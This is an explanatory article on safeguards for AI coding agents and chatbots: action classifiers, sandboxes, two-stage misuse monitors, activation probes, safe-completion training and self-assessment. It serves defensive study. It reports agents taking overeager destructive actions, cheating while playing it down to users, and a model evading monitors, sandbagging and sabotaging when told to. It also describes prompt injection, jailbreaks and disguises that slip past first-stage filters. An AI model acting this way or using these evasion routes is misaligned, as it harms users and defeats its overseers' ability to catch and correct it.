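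In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and included the agent's own framing. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested. Reading both user messages and tool calls gave the best compromise.

Withholding text also removes honest evidence. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tries to cancel one with a particular number. The classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), which describes tests of the system by the safety company Apollo Research, treats this as a general tradeoff, because a monitor needs enough context to decide, but more text increases cost, delay and exposure to prompt injection.

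One answer is to give the classifier specific facts from a source the agent does not control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. Auto mode also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

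The classifier ignores auto-mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. But it does read CLAUDE.md, which often comes with the project too. This is useful when the file contains a restriction, such as never overwriting shared history. An operator copying this design should test whether a permissive instruction in the same file can also get an action approved. It would be safer to let such files add restrictions but never remove them.

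### Evidence the agent could create

Ignoring an agent's explanations does not help much if the agent can alter the facts that the classifier relies on. Several of auto mode's rules deal with this:

- The classifier trusts the remote repositories that were set up when the session began, but not any that the agent adds later.
- The agent may install software packages that the project already lists. The default rules that Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduced at launch withdraw this permission if the agent has changed the list during the session.
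- If a user says to wait for a review before releasing the software, the agent's own view that the review has happened does not lift the restriction.
- The agent may read the records of its sessions but not write to them.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so all of the second agent's actions look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the task before the handover, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, because something that agent read along the way may have redirected it.

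### Judging the effect and not the wrapper

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it will do, regardless of how the agent presents it. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the program. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and when a script assembles a command, the classifier judges the assembled command. Otherwise, an agent could get a low-risk label by putting a dangerous operation inside something that looked routine.

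The classifier can apply this rule only to code that appears in the transcript. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project's build file defines what "clean" means. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records changes to files, access to passwords and attempts to connect to the network. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

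The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly destroyed a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Setup | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
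| Caper's approver without the effects report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same approver with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same approver with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last three rows come from the team's own test software. Without observed effects, the approver could reduce harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects did not solve this, because the approver remained uncertain. Making a classifier stricter is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the missing evidence.

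Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results do not measure the product Anthropic sells. They also designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command. On a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper lowered the share ending in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Caper's approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as without the effects report. Running the command in the isolated copy adds about half a second if Caper allows it and 1.5 seconds if Caper blocks it. Caper cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, so the copy's network access needs to be cut off or redirected. A tool might also behave differently during the trial run, and the team did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

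### What the two stages catch

Auto mode's fast filter and its slower second stage receive the same text except for the final instruction. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 20 of them are dangerous. At those rates, the expected results are:

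| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,980 | About 848 | About 40 |
| Dangerous actions caught, out of 20 | 18 to 19 | 16 to 17 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 |

The second stage releases about 800 harmless actions and two dangerous ones. Even then, about 70% of the actions still blocked are harmless.

Those false alarms are tolerable because a block does not end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a task with 500 such actions has an 87% chance of at least one block. Long tasks would be impractical if the agent stopped for help after every block.

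The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. Nine misses out of 52 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, or between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions in the example. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Since March, Anthropic has also revised the classifier's rules, and the classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

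### Why most misses came from misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous deletion or change to shared infrastructure but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. The agent tried to overwrite the shared version history, and the classifier counted the request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

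The classifier has to decide both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised that particular danger, so training it to recognise a wider range of dangerous commands would not fix these errors. An operator should record the two judgements separately to tell a missed danger from a misread approval. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

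The current rules define consent narrowly. A user who wants to override a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code to overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier applies its rules in this order:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user says. By default, these cover sending private data outside the trusted environment.
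2. Soft denials block other dangerous actions unless an exception or clear consent applies.
3. Exceptions allow routine actions that would otherwise match a soft denial.
4. Specific consent from the user overrides any soft denials that remain.

A hard denial makes it impossible to misread consent for that kind of action. Someone who does want to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is inconvenient, so hard denials suit only a few severe kinds of harm.

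A restriction that a user states in conversation can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, because the classifier rereads such restrictions from the transcript before each decision. A permanent deny-rule does not depend on the transcript, so it is safer for anything that must never happen.

### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests that it published in August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. In the largest test, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%.

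When Anthropic compared the decisions one by one, auto mode had blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers had blocked only six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This result applies to tired or inattentive reviewers of routine prompts. It is weak evidence about a careful engineer checking a single change to an important system, and Anthropic still recommends human review for such changes.

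A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository was public, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. The 7% figure comes from attacks designed to fool the classifier,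 so it does not measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its equivalent, Auto-review. These rates are of limited use for comparing the two reviewers, because the underlying models were not equally vulnerable. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there was almost nothing left for it to stop. Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

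### An outside measure of unneeded access

*Ajar*, a study independent of Anthropic, reported a less favourable result. For each of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the researchers presented the defence with calls that the task did not need. They weighted these calls by potential harm, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read.

Auto mode allowed 30% of this weighted total. Four other defences allowed between 8% and 13% in the main comparison. But auto mode lowered the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points, while one competitor lowered it by at least 35. This is partly because auto mode looks for dangerous actions, whereas most of the others try to limit the agent to what the task requires.

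The tasks did not require all of the extra access. A defence called Progent, using the same model to make decisions, allowed about 10% and had no measured effect on task completion. However, Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls that its agent proposed, and none of the tasks involved writing software. The result is a good reason to test for unneeded access in one's own service, but a weak basis for predicting how much auto mode allows during coding.

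### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally has no network access and can usually change files only in the current workspace. Actions within those limits run without review. A second agent decides whether to allow actions that would exceed them.

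OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation shows that this second agent reads more than auto mode's classifier does.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those outside the safe tools, allow-rules and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| User's messages | Read | Read |
| Agent's visible updates | Not read | Read |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Not read | Not read |
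| Tool results | Not read | Relevant ones read |
| Repeated denials | Falls back to the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Auto-review can check where a job number came from, but the agent's account and text planted by an attacker can also influence its decision. OpenAI limits this danger by having the reviewer decide only whether one action should run. The main agent, by contrast, is trying to finish a task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle.

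*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Auto mode missed 17%, but that rate came from real cases, so these results don't show that the reviewer is better. The reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections in three main categories, but 90.2% when the team included other kinds, such as deletion and tampering. The team considered many of the extra misses too minor to block.

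Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox without making a request. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached it.

In Codex, the low-risk category consists largely of actions the operating system lets the agent take. An agent cannot get an action into that category by describing it as safe, so the label is more reliable than one based on a description. But users can weaken it with broad rules like those that auto mode suspends. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

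### Labels that tools give themselves

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets each tool supply labels for its own risk. These labels can mark the tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to call repeatedly, or limited to a closed set of data. An application might skip a confirmation prompt for a tool labeled read-only.

A tool's developer writes its label, so the protocol calls the label a hint. Applications must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust. A tool labeled read-only can still delete files, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. If a tool has no label, the standard's default is that it can make destructive changes and reach outside systems.

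Contributors disagreed about whether to include such hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use information that it could not trust. Another contributor wanted applications to ignore hints from untrusted servers. Under the eventual compromise, each application determines how much weight to give a hint, based on what is known about the server. A company that runs its own tools can base its policy on their hints, while hints from an unknown server are background information at best.

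In practice, most applications trust any tool the user has chosen to install, and they vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A false "read-only" label could also let an outside tool call skip Auto-review, which examines some of these calls because their labels indicate that they need approval.

An operator can use these labels safely by letting them increase scrutiny but not reduce it. A developer gains little by falsely calling a tool destructive, so that label is worth believing, but an untrusted developer may gain a great deal by falsely calling a tool harmless. Even an accurate label covers only one tool, and a tool that searches email becomes much more dangerous when the same session includes one that can send data to strangers.

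### Would a fixed sandbox be safer?

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objects to relying on any AI model for this kind of protection. A model may give different answers to similar inputs, so nobody can guarantee what it will block. Willison would rather have a sandbox that limits file access and network connections by fixed rules. At launch, auto mode's default rules also let the agent install packages that a project already listed, so they would not protect a user if an attacker had compromised one of those packages.

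Later events supported the objection. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had bypassed auto mode, and that in a few runs auto mode then stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful program.

Fixed limits can stop most attacks, but they can also reduce task success. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) tested the built-in protections of six coding agents, all running the same model. Cutting off the network reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task success fell by 24.5 percentage points because many legitimate tasks needed the same connections. A read-only mode reduced successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.8% and lowered task success by 34 percentage points.

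Anthropic's reply centers on those losses. Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability the agent needs, and people who find it too restrictive may turn off every protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for those users, but people who already work in a well-configured sandbox would be less protected if they replaced it with the classifier.

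A sandbox also cannot account for the purpose of an action. If an agent needs permission to delete files or upload code, fixed rules may not distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the agent chose on its own. Network isolation can also fail. Zhu and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported such failures during security tests.

The two methods work together. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The sandbox should come first wherever the work allows it, because its limits hold even when the classifier is wrong. The classifier can then review requests to go beyond those limits, along with destructive actions inside them. Claude Code now handles network access this way for sandboxed commands. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews the list with the command, and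 the software opens only the approved sites, and only for that command.

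## Checking answers and actions whatever the label

Auto mode and Auto-review examine only the actions that reach them. An operator can rely less on that sorting by running at least one check on everything, including requests classed as low-risk. In the two-category formula, this raises *L*, the share of harmful requests caught despite the low-risk label.

### The limits of a two-stage monitor

The second stage of a two-stage monitor sees only what the first stage flags, so the monitor catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it:

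overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what the first stage flagged

If the first stage catches 95% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those, the monitor catches 85.5% overall (0.95 × 0.90). A perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%. If a disguise cuts the first stage's rate to 60%, the overall rate falls to 54%, even though the second stage still catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives. The operator therefore has to test the two stages together, and can check a random sample of unflagged traffic to see what the first stage misses.

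False positive rates multiply in the same way, which makes the design attractive. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second stage upholds 5% of those flags, the monitor blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. Since a first-stage flag doesn't block a request by itself, the operator can set that stage to flag many requests.

Anthropic ran into the first-stage problem when it searched its own records. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent's search to find the relevant ones. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident.

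Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Its first stage was harder to mislead because a model must connect to an outside system to break into it, however innocent the rest of the transcript looks.

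### OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6

OpenAI applies a two-stage monitor to all conversations with its GPT-5.6 models. First, a fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model trained for safety work compares the content with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

The first stage works better if it screens for topic rather than apparent intent. A user who claims to be a student is still asking about viruses, so the claim should not keep the request from reaching the second stage. A disguise that hides the topic still could. For the two larger models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs two kinds of topical classifier, one of which uses the model's internal activity. If either flags the content, it goes to the second stage.

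Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers that detect signs of a harmful answer while the model is writing it. If one triggers, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends. The smallest model, Luna, lacks these classifiers, so an operator that routes requests among the three models should record that difference in its inventory.

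OpenAI tested the whole monitor on difficult cases from real traffic, its own investigations and artificial examples.

| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer, independent errors would give an overall recall of about 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The actual overall recall in cybersecurity is less than one point higher than the recall for answers alone. The monitor therefore tends to miss the same cases in both the prompt and the answer, so an operator cannot count the two checks as separate layers of protection.

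OpenAI is less worried about individual misses by its monitor because it expects serious harm to take many steps. If the monitor missed 19.4% of harmful cybersecurity turns and each miss were independent, someone who needed five turns would evade it on all five only about 0.03% of the time. But a disguise that works on one turn will often work on the next, so OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

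In one test, OpenAI applied the best universal jailbreak from its automated search to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The model's training to refuse gave almost no protection, and the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, success fell to 10.0%, and then to zero after OpenAI responded to that attack, which shows that a separate monitor can stop most of the harm after the model has been fooled.

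In outside testing, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and live classifier labels, which ordinary attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

### Activation probes on all traffic

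An activation probe is cheap because it reuses calculations that the model has already made. At each token, the model produces a long list of numbers representing what it has processed so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

*P*(harmful) = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of internal values, *W* the weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues take *ψ* from every layer of the model. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

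Two changes to the training improved the probe. The first averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. The second dealt with conversations that turn harmful only partway through. If training labelled every token in such a conversation harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings as harmful. The team instead gave each token a weight proportional to e^*z*, where *z* is its averaged score. A token with a score of 2 then gets about 150 times the weight of one with a score of −3, so the training concentrates on the part where the harm appears.

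The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain weapons-related information. It did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Replacing the first stage of the team's two-stage system saves so much compute because the first stage used most of it. In an earlier version, a classifier that used a third as much compute as the second stage read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. If reading everything with the second-stage classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier system took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The probe that replaced it uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic,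 so the new system takes about 0.055 units. That is about one eighth as much, which matches the reduction the team reports.

The final system also changes how the two stages interact. In an ordinary cascade, the second stage can dismiss the first stage's concern completely. Here, the probe's score still counts in the final decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75, although the classifier alone would have treated the exchange as harmless. Combining them works well because their errors overlap less than the errors of two text classifiers do.

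A disguise can still succeed by keeping the probe's score below the threshold, because the second stage then never runs. The operator can make this harder by setting the threshold low, so that even weakly suspicious exchanges reach the second stage. In a month of real traffic, the threshold was low enough that the probe passed on about 110 exchanges for every one that the full system flagged for refusal.

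The results for weapons-related requests are consistent with the idea that a model must internally represent a harmful request accurately to answer it, and that a probe will therefore detect the request however it is worded. In those cases, the answer itself contains dangerous information. The results do not establish the same for harmless-looking pieces of a larger project, because the model may have no internal representation of a purpose it was never told. The test exchanges were also limited to 20,000 tokens, much shorter than many agent sessions.

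### Reading the answer together with the request

Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, which left two gaps. A requester could scatter a harmful question through a longer, innocent-looking text, or have the model write an answer whose meaning was clear only to someone who had seen the question. An exchange classifier closes much of these gaps by reading both the request and the answer. It checks the request first, then the answer in batches as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

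Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four systems. The researchers counted a bypass as serious only if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older classifiers | Serious bypasses and attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
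| Exchange classifier on everything | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the answer in context appears to help. The three newer systems together had eight serious bypasses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older one. The evidence that the last system is the safest is much weaker because that system had only one bypass. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

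The last system uses much less compute, but it refuses slightly more ordinary traffic than the two before it. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is often compared with the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the improvement over that version was much smaller.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and never found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one for the two-classifier version during the paid programme either. Experts outside the programme later found one for that version, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so a clean result from paid testers does not prove that no such jailbreak exists.

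An exchange classifier is a good defence against changing the form of a task. If someone asks for a translation of dangerous instructions, the classifier can detect the instructions in the answer. It is less useful when someone lies about their purpose and the rules would allow the same answer for an honest user, and it does little against a project split into ordinary requests. Anthropic trained these classifiers on weapons-related harm, so detecting fraud or surveillance would require additional rules and training data.

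### Training the model to judge its output

A classifier can stop an answer only after the model has started writing it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what its models learn to write. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse, but the decision depended on how the request sounded. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed help with a neutrally worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more like a plan.

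Safe-completion training teaches the model to ask what its answer would enable. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and safer alternatives. It then practises, and two other models grade each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

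The table gives invented scores for four answers to a dual-use question.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions that clearly break the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed help with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward strongly discourages the first answer and does little to encourage a bare refusal. But multiplying the scores also lets helpfulness compensate for a small violation, so the second answer earns a slightly higher reward than the third. An operator who uses this method for severe harms may want to set the reward to zero whenever *s* is below a fixed minimum.

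OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old test was whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, while the new one is whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. If a user announces a plan to hurt people, the model should still refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else, but an innocent explanation should not persuade it to give detailed instructions.

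Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. In the controlled comparison, the new method produced safer answers to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to openly malicious ones. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the safe answers more helpful. AI models did much of the grading, though human reviewers also took part. The prompts came from ordinary use, so the study provides little evidence about people who adapt their wording to the new training.

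OpenAI's approach is part of a wider change in safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that aims for safe and informative answers instead of bare refusals. Its own method changes what the model writes when it refuses, but not which requests it refuses.

Better training leaves fewer harmful answers for other checks to catch, but it does not replace those checks. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without its monitors, 5.7% of answers to severe biology prompts and 8.9% of answers to dual-use ones were unsafe. The prompts were difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

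Lying about the purpose of a request should work less well against a model trained this way, because the dangerous details are the same whoever asks for them. It still works when the harm depends on facts outside the answer, as with the fake login pages, because the code the model writes looks the same whether or not the stated purpose is true.

### Asking the model to assess the conversation afterwards

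*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and its reasons for the assessment.

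The check takes little computing because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, while a separate classifier would have to read everything again. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing that Claude uses for its answers. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

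A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments. Anthropic first trained Claude to reproduce only the assessments, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Claude then practised the task, with rewards for using the right format, spotting violations, choosing the right category and subcategory, recording refusals correctly, and assigning a priority close to the stronger model's.

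On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch about 70%, plus any it flagged that the classifier had missed.

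Because harm is rare, most flags would still be false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, about 93% of flags would be false. Anthropic can tolerate this because it uses the flags to decide what to investigate, not to block conversations. It groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety staff.

Larger models assessed themselves much better. Across four sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all training examples of cyberattacks or fraud, recall on those subjects hardly fell. The method can therefore detect some kinds of misuse missing from its training examples, which is an advantage over a probe trained on a fixed set of harms.

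The check has found cases that Anthropic's other methods missed. It identified more than 100,000 serious child abuse violations from a single business customer, and Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

### Whether a deceived model also misjudges itself

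Self-assessment can fail because a false story that persuaded Claude to answer is still in the conversation when Claude makes the assessment. The best evidence comes from a test that used the assessments to block attacks in real time. According to 凤凰网, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so the check stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

According to the report, the cause is the feedback that attackers get from a visible block but not from a hidden flag. That is a good reason to use the check after the fact, but it cannot fully explain a deceived model's mistakes, because a well-told lie may work on the first attempt, before the attacker has any feedback to learn from.

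Overall recall can hide this problem. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, and Claude refused to help in 60 of them. Those should be easy for Claude to recognise, so suppose it flags 57. To reach 78 overall, it needs to flag only 21 of the 40 conversations in which it helped, or about 53%. A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an online discussion of tools for detecting misuse, similarly argues that the useful measure is recall on very harmful questions that the model answers. An operator can calculate this from self-assessment records if another method checks whether Claude correctly reported when it had refused.

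A model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, so a separate question about safety can help by bringing out a judgement that the model made but did not act on. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that models answered up to 30% of such requests for Claude 3.7 and more than half for Mistral Large. Both models are now old, but the role-play case in Anthropic's threat report shows that the problem persisted into 2026.

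The same study found that simply asking general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a prompt was harmful worked better than using specialised commercial monitors. Some of those monitors recognised known jailbreaks but caught almost none of the plainly worded harmful prompts. This is a serious failing for an operator worried about task reframing, because reframed requests often contain no jailbreak.

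Models also tend to judge their own work more generously than the same work from another model. Testing a model's self-assessment on old transcripts it didn't write may therefore make the self-assessment look better than it is. The operator should test it on answers the model has just given.

Self-assessment also has the stronger model's blind spots. An operator can't rely on it to report the model's own deliberate deception, since a model willing to mislead a user could also mislead the operator. A classifier from a different model family would make some different mistakes, though it would have to read the whole conversation again.

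### Monitoring all tool-using agents

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company monitors all external use in which the model calls tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitor looks for misalignment, meaning model actions that go beyond what users or developers wanted. It checks an agent's session whether or not an earlier classifier flagged the session as risky.

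This removes one chance to get a low-risk label, but the monitor's purpose limits what it can catch. If a user with harmful aims tells Astra a convincing story and Astra does exactly what it was asked, Astra may not have misbehaved. OpenAI needs its misuse monitors for those cases.

An operator should also verify that monitoring meant to cover all traffic does cover all of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a whole category of conversations that went without a check Anthropic intended for weapons-related misuse. A simple way to catch such gaps is to count the requests each model answers and the requests each monitor scores, then investigate any difference.

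Monitors for agents often read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors remained effective with access to the reasoning but were much less reliable when given only the actions. In tests that tempted the model to cheat, its messages to users often omitted or downplayed the cheating, even when its reasoning described it as cheating.

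That advantage shrinks if models reveal less in their reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions when the reasoning reveals the harm and 50% when it has to rely on actions. If *v* is the share of harmful sessions with revealing reasoning, then:

recall = 0.95 × *v* + 0.50 × (1 − *v*)

The monitor catches about 93% when *v* = 0.95, 77% when *v* = 0.6, and 59% when *v* = 0.2. The monitor itself has not changed, so an operator who tested it on an older model would not know that its recall had fallen.

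OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

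The same trend makes reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of this when Astra is also better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

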